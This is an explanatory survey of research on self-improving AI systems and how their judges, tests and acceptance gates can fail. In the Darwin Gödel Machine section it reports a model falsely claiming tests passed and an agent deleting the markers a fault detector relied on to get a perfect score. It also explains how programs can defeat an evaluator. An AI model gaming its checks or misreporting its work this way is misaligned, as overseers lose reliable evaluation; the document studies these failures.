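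| Its own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Its own verdicts, easy puzzles before hard ones | 44.8% |
| Correct answers | 53.3% |

The best self-judged method produced about 60% of the improvement achieved with correct answers. Its gains shrank over successive rounds, from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8, even though the researchers reported the best of several settings for the later rounds. On puzzles with six to eight people, three self-judged rounds raised accuracy from 10.3% to 19.7%, while one self-judged round followed by one with correct answers raised it to 30.2%.

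Model size made a large difference. A model with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% when it revised its solutions using its own feedback, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with correct answers. So a capable enough model can sometimes do nearly as well without an answer key. On other reasoning tasks, though, self-judged training brought modest gains and sometimes did harm. Qi and colleagues note that they deliberately studied a simple loop, without tools or other models, so their results don't set a limit for every kind of self-improvement.

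### Correct answers that models fail to choose

A model can also judge its own answers without training, by writing several and choosing one. Jain tested this in *The Self-Verification Cliff* on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one on only 41.9%.

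Jain reports that choosing still recovered 36% of the possible improvement, which implies that a single answer was right about 35% of the time. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Voting for the most common answer did not solve the problem.

Replacing the model's own judgement with that of a stronger model from another company raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 percentage points, and using a weaker outside judge lowered it by 2.3. This agrees with Song and colleagues' table, but the test had 86 problems, so the differences are only three problems and two. Jain also argues that the shortfall grows as models improve, because the better of the two models had the larger shortfall, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

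A judge cannot choose a correct answer from a list that has none, but its comments can help a model write one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) tests a method that uses the judge's findings to write more answers before choosing again. The method did better than choosing from the original list in nine of 16 comparisons, equally well in four and worse in three. When all five original answers to a coding problem were wrong, the method found a correct one 15% of the time with a Gemma model and 3% with a Qwen model.

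A model's verdict on its answer may also be less informative than the probability it originally gave that answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares the two by how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5. On school science questions, asking a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to check its answers raised the score from 0.75 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, checking did clearly worse than the original probability, which scored 0.74. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it when checking its answer.

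### Self-criticism without outside information

The same weakness affects loops in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft. Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In one study in their survey, nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently. Models do better when they recheck explicit requirements, such as a word limit, than when they reconsider an open-ended argument. Almost all the newer systems in the survey therefore give the model external information, such as the result of running its code.

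*The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that a model that rereads its own text has nothing to correct it and can only rephrase what it wrote, whereas people get corrections from their senses, from other people and from the results of their actions. On this view, a model needs new data, a reward or retrieved facts to improve.

This claim is too strong if it includes loops that train a model on its own verdicts, because the Gemma models improved at logic puzzles that way. Comparing many attempts can draw on knowledge that a single rereading does not. But these gains also levelled off, and the model already had to know enough to judge its attempts.

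### Learning to judge with the answer in view

When weak judging limits a self-improvement loop, developers can train the judge. Training on correct final answers teaches it which solutions are wrong but not where they go wrong. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a reference solution to locate the errors. A model that can't find the flaw in an argument can often find it when given a correct argument, because it then only has to compare the two.

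The method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Both receive a problem and an attempted solution, but only the teacher receives the reference solution. The student writes a verdict and comments, and training moves the probability it gives each next word towards the teacher's. Training also rewards the student when its verdict is right. Afterwards, the student can judge attempts at new problems without a reference solution. It can still be wrong, so it is a judge rather than a verifier in the strict sense, despite the method's name.

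Training the student to copy comments the teacher had already written didn't help. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that the student goes wrong as soon as its wording departs from the teacher's, because it was never trained to continue from its own sentences.

They tested the method in a loop where a model writes a solution, the judge comments on it, and the model revises. In the table, the "hardest" science problems are those that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had never solved in earlier attempts. It had solved the "hard" ones less than 20% of the time.

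| System | Hardest problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model, no judge | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| 8B model, untrained judge | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| 8B model, trained judge | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| 235B model, no judge | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The comparison with the larger model is not entirely fair, because the smaller one could revise its answers. The comparison between the two judges is fairer, and training made a large difference there. In mathematics, the trained judge as much as doubled the success rate. With the untrained judge, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed the same. When both judges accepted the same share of solutions, the trained judge's acceptances were three to five times as likely to be right.

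Wu and Raghunathan also used the judge to improve the model that writes the solutions. They took a model that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve and trained it to revise its work after comments from the judge. Its first attempts, written before it saw any comments, improved as well, from 37% to 48% on hard mathematics problems. The same amount of extra reinforcement learning without the judge brought no gain.

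When the model commented on its own work instead, without reference solutions, its first attempts improved almost as much. Their average score on the hard and hardest problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained judge. But the rewards still depended on correct final answers, so the training still relied on people. The company could train a judge in the same way if it had a good reference repair for each of its 200 bugs. The judge would probably learn little about maintainability if those repairs were tangled.

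### A judge that changes during the search

Wu and Raghunathan trained their judge and then kept it fixed. Iacob and colleagues built a loop, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that replaces its judge as the search continues. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

The search keeps an archive of programs. Each contains an agent that does the task, a judge, and an editing agent that can rewrite all the instructions and code, including its own. They cannot change the separate scoring program. The search alternates between making edited copies and testing the programs already in the archive.

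The system runs in stages called epochs. During each epoch, it scores every agent with the same frozen judge, so the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the editing agents produce candidate judges, which the system tests on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers. For judges of research papers, the anchor is 100 papers that human reviewers had accepted or rejected.

At the end of each epoch, the judge with the highest score on the anchor takes over. The score is a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the range of plausible values. A challenger that gets nine out of ten examples right scores about 0.64, while one that gets 80 out of 100 right scores about 0.73 and wins, because the larger number of examples makes its accuracy less uncertain.

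When a new judge replaces an old one, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge. It keeps the results of ordinary software tests, which did not depend on it. If the system kept the old judge's scores, they would outweigh the new ones. In a control experiment that kept them, changing the judge barely altered the ranking of the agents.

Each change means scoring some agents again, so the opportunities to change become rarer, coming after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if every change required repeating all earlier evaluations, the total would be less than twice the search budget B, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + B is less than 2B.

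The system can also learn from what a displaced judge let through. It collects the AI-written papers or code that the old judge had accepted and rewards new judges for rejecting them. With this addition, a judge's score becomes

½ × good anchor examples accepted + ¼ × bad anchor examples rejected + ¼ × collected outputs rejected,

where each quantity is a share between 0 and 1. A judge that rejects everything scores only 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything. But the formula treats all the collected outputs as bad, so it also penalises a judge for accepting a good one.

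### What the Red Queen search achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. Apart from the reward-design experiment with walking robots, the main results come from one run of each search.

| Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE coding tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot coding tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
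| AI-written papers accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Accuracy of the paper reviewer | 88% | 84% |
| Average proof score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Proofs given full marks | 45.0% | 48.3% |

The coding tasks already had tests, so the system added an AI code reviewer as a second evaluator. On DeepSWE, the system passed 23 of 28 tasks instead of 21. On Polyglot, it passed about 119 of 166 instead of 116, though the search also needed fewer tokens, the units of text that determine its cost.

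The reviewers' verdicts may not have produced the better DeepSWE agent. The search changed its reviewer three times before it wrote that agent. Every reviewer before the final one accepted more than 80% of the code that failed the tests, so their verdicts were weak evidence of quality. The final reviewer distinguished good code from bad but was too strict. On code that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the code that failed and only 47% of the code that passed. The search may have benefited more from edits to code that the agent and reviewer shared. The better result could also have been luck, since there was one run of each kind and the difference was two tasks.

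Iacob and colleagues suggest that a code reviewer can catch qualities that tests miss, such as maintainability. The Polyglot anchor might have encouraged this, since it contains real accepted and rejected code changes. But the reviewers evolved rules under which they consider maintainability last and never reject code for its style alone. The DeepSWE anchor gave them even less encouragement to look beyond the tests, because its labels came from the tests. The coding results count tests passed, so they can't show whether the code became easier to maintain.

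The largest gain was in paper writing, where no benchmark could score the papers directly. One of the four AI reviewers on the panel came from the Red Queen search itself. Excluding that reviewer, the average acceptance rate still rose from about 26% to 44%. But the reviewers disagreed greatly, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 5%. No human reviewer read the papers, so the gain shows that they became more persuasive to AI reviewers, not that the research improved.

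The fixed-evaluator search produced a more accurate paper reviewer, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Rewarding new reviewers for rejecting previously accepted AI papers removed most of this difference but reduced accuracy on human papers to 80%. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody measured.

Proof writing was the least convincing success. The Red Queen prover had a higher average score than a hand-designed prover, which averaged 4.07, but only because one of the three AI graders had evolved with it. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the Red Queen prover's proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%, for an average of 48.3%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the hand-designed prover's proofs. Without the Red Queen grader, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed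 prover 4.08, a negligible difference on 20 problems. A prover and a grader that evolve together may learn to suit each other, even when the grader does well on an anchor of human grades.

### What the anchor cannot measure

The anchor keeps the judge from drifting, but it also limits what the judge can learn. Suppose an anchor has 100 examples and the system compares judges on all of them. Each new judge must get at least one more example right than the last, so there can be at most 100 replacements. After that, a judge that detects something the examples do not cover has no advantage.

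Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a poor anchor lets judges drift, while a good one limits them to the distinctions it already makes. Any further progress has to come from other objectives, such as rejecting the AI papers that earlier judges accepted. The researchers would like the anchor to become a guardrail instead of the target. But people would still have to choose the new objectives, and they could not use the anchor to check whether those objectives rewarded anything worthwhile beyond its examples. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, reports that the team considers the work preliminary and wants to run longer searches.

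### Critiques and debate

Another way to improve the evaluator is to give people AI-written critiques, which Jan Leike proposed for code. These can help people recognise real faults they would otherwise miss, but they can also mislead people with false claims that sound convincing.

Debate adds a second model that argues against the first. One might argue that a repair to a program is safe and the other that it is not. They present evidence and answer each other, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Training can then reward the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so the judge needs to understand only the point in dispute and not the whole program.

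*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces the idea to early experiments in which a judge with limited information classified an image more accurately after debaters revealed details of it. Many later experiments also gave the debaters evidence that the judge lacked. When weak judges assessed stronger models in mathematics, coding and logic, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

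The case for debate as a source of trusted rewards also depends on the assumptions that training settles on good strategies, that the models explore enough to find them, and that debaters have no effective way to hide a mistake in an argument so complicated that the opponent cannot expose it. The last assumption raises Wentworth's objection to easy checking in another form, since a debate helps only if someone finds the flaw and can explain it.

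*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives some support for using human judges. In its experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. If debate made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers controlled for judges who already knew the answers. But the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after debate, and an improvement on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

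Weaker AI judges did not benefit in the same way. This is a problem for self-improvement loops, which need thousands of judgements and would have to use AI judges for most of them. Developers could still reserve human-judged debates for a few hundred difficult examples and use the results as the loop's anchor. If the debates led people to the right answers, the anchor would contain distinctions they could not have made unaided.

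## What can be proved about automatic acceptance

Training can make a judge more accurate, and an anchor can keep it from drifting, but neither guarantees that the next change the judge accepts is a real improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic evaluator can give that guarantee for every possible program without also rejecting some real improvements.

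They study gates, which are programs that compare the current version of an agent with a proposed one, always finish, and either accept or reject the proposal. A gate is sound if it never accepts a proposal that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. "Improvement" means doing better on the true objective, regardless of test results. The company's script violates soundness when it accepts a faked repair, and completeness when a faulty test makes it reject a correct one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

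### A program that works only if the gate rejects it

Moser and colleagues use a very simple true objective in their proof. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 if it does anything else, including running forever. If the current program outputs 0, a proposed program is an improvement exactly when it outputs 1.

Now suppose somebody claims to have a gate that is both sound and complete. An opponent can copy the gate's code into a new program that does the following:

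1. Run the gate on the current program and this new program.
2. If the gate accepts the new program, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, output 1.

The gate always finishes, so the new program does too. If the gate accepts the program, the program outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the program outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The same argument works against any gate. It requires a program that can refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such programs exist.

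The proof extends to any true objective that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program does better than another. The result is therefore close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Moser and colleagues accept that their result about gates nearly restates his theorem. Their proof adds an explicit program that defeats the gate by using the gate's own verdict, a formal counterpart of an agent that games its evaluator.

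They also show that searching for an improvement is no easier than judging a proposal. Suppose a gate can read the code of the program that writes a list of proposals, and only has to pick one improvement from the list if there is one. The program can start the list with a proposal that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest with copies of the current program. The gate then either picks the first proposal, which makes it fail, or misses the only improvement on the list.

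Neither theorem covers properties of how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a program can check by counting them. Two programs can behave identically but differ in maintainability, so neither theorem rules out an exact test for maintainability.

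### Why randomness and secrecy do not help

The proof also rules out reliable gates that make some decisions at random, even though no program can predict those decisions. Suppose such a gate always finishes and, for every proposal, gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. It can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips on any one proposal, so an ordinary program could work through them all and give the more probable answer, which would always be right. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the proof has shown cannot exist.

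Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective in a self-improvement loop, because every acceptance or rejection gives the agent more evidence about how the gate works. A gate whose behaviour depends on earlier proposals is still vulnerable, because in each state it can reach, some program defeats it.

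### Checking everything within a time limit

The guarantee holds again if the company limits how long programs may run and how many proposals the gate considers. The gate can then run the current program and every proposal up to the time limit, and pick a proposal only if it scores higher within that limit. If the list contains any such proposal, the gate will always find one. The company also has to limit how long the agent may take to write each proposal, or the gate could wait forever for the next one.

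The self-referential program no longer works, because it has to run the gate before it can answer. The gate runs each program for the full time limit, so the self-referential program runs out of time and scores 0.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit must sometimes take about as long as the limit itself. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

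### How the score can rise while performance falls

The gate's guarantee covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise that score and lower the true one. Suppose an agent has four tasks and the gate allows ten seconds for each. The true objective is to solve as many tasks as possible, however long they take. A "slow" answer in the table is correct but takes eleven seconds.

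| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | fast | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 3 |
| After two updates | fast | fast | fails | fails | 2 | 2 |

Each of the two updates makes one slow answer fast and breaks another task. The gate measures the gain but not the loss, because the broken task was already scoring zero. Both updates therefore meet the gate's standard, and it accepts them.

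The gate calculates its score without error, but the score leaves out correct answers that arrive late. No program here refers to the gate, and nobody is trying to cheat. The cause also differs from that of over-optimisation against a reward model, where the reward model has learned people's preferences imperfectly.

If the company reruns all three versions with a limit of twenty seconds, they score 4, 3 and 2, and the loss is obvious. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit in every round and a longer one from time to time. The company would need to keep its old versions, or their scores under the longer limit, because a score of 2 alone does not show that anything has got worse.

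The longer limit would also miss some answers, such as those that take twenty-one seconds. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast performance could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of longer evaluations. Extra time also does not help measure abilities that no test covers.

### Gates that demand a proof

A gate can stay sound without a time limit if it gives up completeness. It can require every proposal to come with a proof that the new version is better, and accept only proposals whose proofs pass a proof checker. The Gödel machine works this way. As long as the rules of proof are sound, such a gate never accepts a change for the worse.

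A system that accepts only proved improvements will miss infinitely many real ones. Proving that a new program beats the current one requires proving that the current one fails. If the current program fails by running forever, no test run can establish this, because the program might still stop a moment later. No sound proof system can prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so.

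Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test a company could realistically run. Proving the program safe would prove the conjecture, which nobody has done, so a gate that requires a proof must reject it.

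Pérez-Acle also shows that for every sound set of checkable rules, there is a safe program about as long as the rules that they cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and acts unsafely only if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the rules would have certified an unsafe program, which sound rules never do. The search therefore finds nothing, and the program is safe.

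Many useful systems have this limitation. eBPF programs are small extensions that run inside an operating system's core, and the system's checker admits only those it can prove safe. Developers can also build from parts they have already checked. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that a finite set of proven models, combined only by operations that are also proven, can produce infinitely many systems with the desired property. A self-improvement loop restricted in this way would be safer, but it could not adopt a better design that needs an unproven part.

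People may still have to supply the facts on which a proof rests. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies a program that learns a rule by questioning a teacher. If the program is given a finite set of questions guaranteed to distinguish the possible rules, it can determine when it has learned enough. No program can produce such a set for every collection of rules, even when each collection contains only two rules.

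### Keeping the total risk finite

A gate that makes occasional mistakes might be good enough if the mistakes stay rare over the whole life of the loop. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies this for gates that judge whether a change is safe, which is a different question from whether it is an improvement. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round n, and tₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires

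Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ tₙ = ∞.

The condition on δₙ keeps the total risk finite. A constant error rate of 1% fails it, because the total risk then grows without limit. The condition on tₙ rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting everything.

Scrivens proves that a classifier cannot meet both conditions if its risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. A classifier here judges a change from a limited description of it, and Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in that description. Making the gate stricter then also excludes safe changes, according to the bound

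tₙ ≤ C δₙ^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose C is 2, β is 0.75, and the risk falls as 1/n². Then tₙ is at most 2/n^1.5, which adds up to about 5.2 over infinitely many rounds. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept only about five on average, however long the loop ran.

There is an exception. If the risk falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n (ln n)²), its total is still finite, and Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier might then meet both conditions. For a fixed number of rounds N and a total risk B, there is a separate limit on the expected number of safe changes a classifier accepts:

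N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

The formula assumes that safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With a million rounds and a total risk of 1, the limit is about 87 when Δ = 1 and about 40,000 when Δ = 3, so it depends heavily on how well the description separates safe changes from unsafe ones.

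Scrivens contrasts classifiers with a verifier that measures how far a change moves the system from a version already known to be safe. Suppose a robot's path clears every obstacle by at least half a metre in a fixed set of scenarios, and someone has proved that changing its controller's weights moves the path by at most 50 metres per unit of distance between the old and new weights. Any change smaller than 0.5/50 = 0.01 is then safe in those scenarios. The verifier accepts all such changes and rejects the rest, so δₙ is zero while tₙ can stay above zero.

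The difference between classifiers and verifiers is less fundamental than it looks, because a classifier could also be given the distance from the safe version and apply exactly the same rule. The overlap assumption would then fail, because no change within the safe distance is unsafe. The verifier's advantage therefore comes from the proved bound and from access to the right measurement.

Scrivens tested both kinds of gate on a small simulated robot controller in a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). The error rates of all 18 classifiers failed the conditions. The verifier accepted no changes as large as those the classifiers had judged, but it accepted all 500 changes that were about 30 times smaller. To move further from the original controller, the system had to stop at intervals and thoroughly check a new starting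 version. Ten such stages improved the controller's performance by about 10%.

The guarantee also depends on how reliable the bound and the safety check are. In a robot-arm test with obstacles, where Scrivens estimated the bound instead of proving it, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. When Scrivens further trained a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, the final version passed a ten-prompt safety check. In another run, a 50-prompt check rejected 20 of the 49 versions it examined, and the final model failed it.

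### How much the worst case matters

The impossibility proof shows that every gate fails on some program, but it does not show that failures are common. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million short random programs, only 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running it for 128 steps missed none. When Pérez-Acle wrote programs to defeat seven quick checkers, every checker failed at every time limit.

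A self-improving agent's proposals fall somewhere between these cases. The loop selects for whatever the gate accepts, so the proposals are not random, but the agent does not necessarily look for the one program that would defeat the gate. A gate could be wrong about infinitely many programs and still be right about every repair the company's agent proposes. Real loops also have time limits and finite lists of proposals, so the drift example is more relevant to them than the impossibility proof.

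The proof requires putting a copy of the gate inside the proposed program, so it does not apply to a gate that consults a person, who cannot be copied into a program. The company's reviewer can still make mistakes, and an agent can still learn what she tends to approve.

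## Self-improvement in code

The best-known systems that rewrite their own programs are coding agents. Code suits a self-improvement loop because a script can test and time a proposed repair, usually within minutes and without human help. A coding agent is also made of code, so the skill its tests measure is close to the skill it needs to improve itself.

Running a program on chosen inputs does not show how easily another programmer could change the code, what an attacker could do with it, or whether it does what its users need.

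### What tests and timing can measure

Much of the research on self-improving coding agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and developers later fixed. An agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or proposed change. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the patched code must pass two sets of tests, those that failed because of the problem and those that already passed. The second set catches damage to the rest of the program only where the project had tests for it.

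Timing gives a finer score than passing or failing, and it stays useful after every version works, because a working program can often be made faster. In *FrontierRefactor* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks, agents speed up existing code without changing its outward behaviour. The benchmark first timed each original program against itself. On the median task, an apparent gain of up to about 7% could be noise, and 15 tasks were dropped because their timing varied too much. A loop that kept every version measured as 2% faster would therefore often keep a change that did nothing. Timing also doesn't measure clarity, and programmers often make code harder to read when they make it faster.

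### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with test results because they considered such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. Their search starts with one simple agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The model's weights never change, so all the improvement has to come from the program around it. Each round has four steps:

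1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The search tests the copy on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

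The company's script keeps only the winner of each round. It would have thrown away two ancestors of the best agent in the Darwin search, because each did worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. A separate search raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to attempt a repair several times and have a model choose the best attempt. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits, the gains soon tapered off, so some of the progress came from agents becoming better at editing agents.

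Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents under conditions that the search had not scored.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

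The agents had clearly learned more than the answers to one set of tasks. But both benchmarks grade code by running tests, so a habit of writing tangled code that passes tests would carry over from one to the other just as well.

### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues also used the search to correct a fault in the agent. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

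To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program put markers in its record whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned one point for avoiding this and, only if it earned that point, a second for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was an average over three tasks.

In a search of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault being tested. Another scored the maximum of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it still had the fault. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on from its program, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing. A script that selected the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the second one.

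The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, who cheated more often when they could read it. Hiding the code was not enough because the detector relied on a record that the agent's own program produced. Keeping the record outside that program would have prevented this trick.

In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber considers a related danger, that his machine could replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises large rewards. He answers that the machine would first have to prove the replacement useful according to its present utility function. The Darwin machine needed no such proof, only a higher score, which it got by deleting the markers.

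### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin search assumes that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. On a scale where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction, the correlation in the Darwin search was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. Some agents with high scores had descendants that scored poorly, and some with modest scores had descendants that scored well.

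Wang and colleagues therefore score an agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade.

Suppose the search has tested two agents and their offspring as follows.

| | Agent's own result | Descendants' results | Own score | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 9 of 40 | 60% | 21/60 = 35% |
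| Agent B | 8 of 20 | 28 of 40 | 40% | 36/60 = 60% |

The Huxley search favours B, whereas a search guided by the agents' own scores would favour A. For each agent, the Huxley search draws a random number from the range of plausible clade scores, then edits the agent with the highest draw. It does this instead of taking the highest clade score because a clade with few results may have been lucky or unlucky. Such a clade has a wide range, so its agent still has a chance of being chosen. The search also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on an agent that keeps failing.

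The clade score predicted the descendants' best result much better than the Darwin score did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the estimate. Both correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the clade score's advantage on SWE-bench was small, at 0.51 compared with 0.41.

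Both searches started from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each was allowed 800 attempts at single tasks. The Huxley search reached 56.7% and the Darwin search 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley search used less than half the processor time, 517 hours instead of 1,231, partly because it ran edits and tests in parallel. In a longer search on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues caution that agents can overfit to such a benchmark, whether people or machines design them. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

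The clade score can reflect a quality that no single test measures. An agent whose program is too tangled to edit safely may do well on tests itself but have offspring that crash, which lowers its clade score. The search can therefore select for maintainability in the agent's own program without anyone defining it, although Wang and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

This does not extend to the repairs the agent writes for other people. The benchmark discards each repair after testing it, so no descendant ever has to work with it. The company could change that by assigning its 200 bugs in sequence on one program, so that the agent builds each repair on its earlier ones. A tangled repair could then lower the agent's score later in the sequence. The tests would take longer, and they would detect only problems that appear before the sequence ends. A line of agents that learned to fool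 the tests would still get a high score, because the company would use the same tests on every descendant.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

The maintainers of an open-source project read each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and decide whether to merge it into the main version. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a model or a person.

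Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR had them review human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that many rejections were over final details.

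Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem, so the tests had also missed functional errors.

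METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style faults. The study covered only a quarter of the benchmark's projects, and the newest model tested dates from September 2025.

Comparing models shows that code quality is only loosely related to test results. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same number of passing patches under review (61, 60 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, with little change in test results.

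METR also checked whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores was growing. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly, but the difference became small and uncertain when METR counted only models that were the best of their time. There is good evidence that tests overstate code quality, but only weak evidence that they overstate how fast it is improving.

A METR study found that open-source developers worked more slowly in early 2025 when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench tasks. METR thinks the time needed to bring code that passes tests up to a project's standard may explain a little of the slowdown.

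### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one problem. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed.

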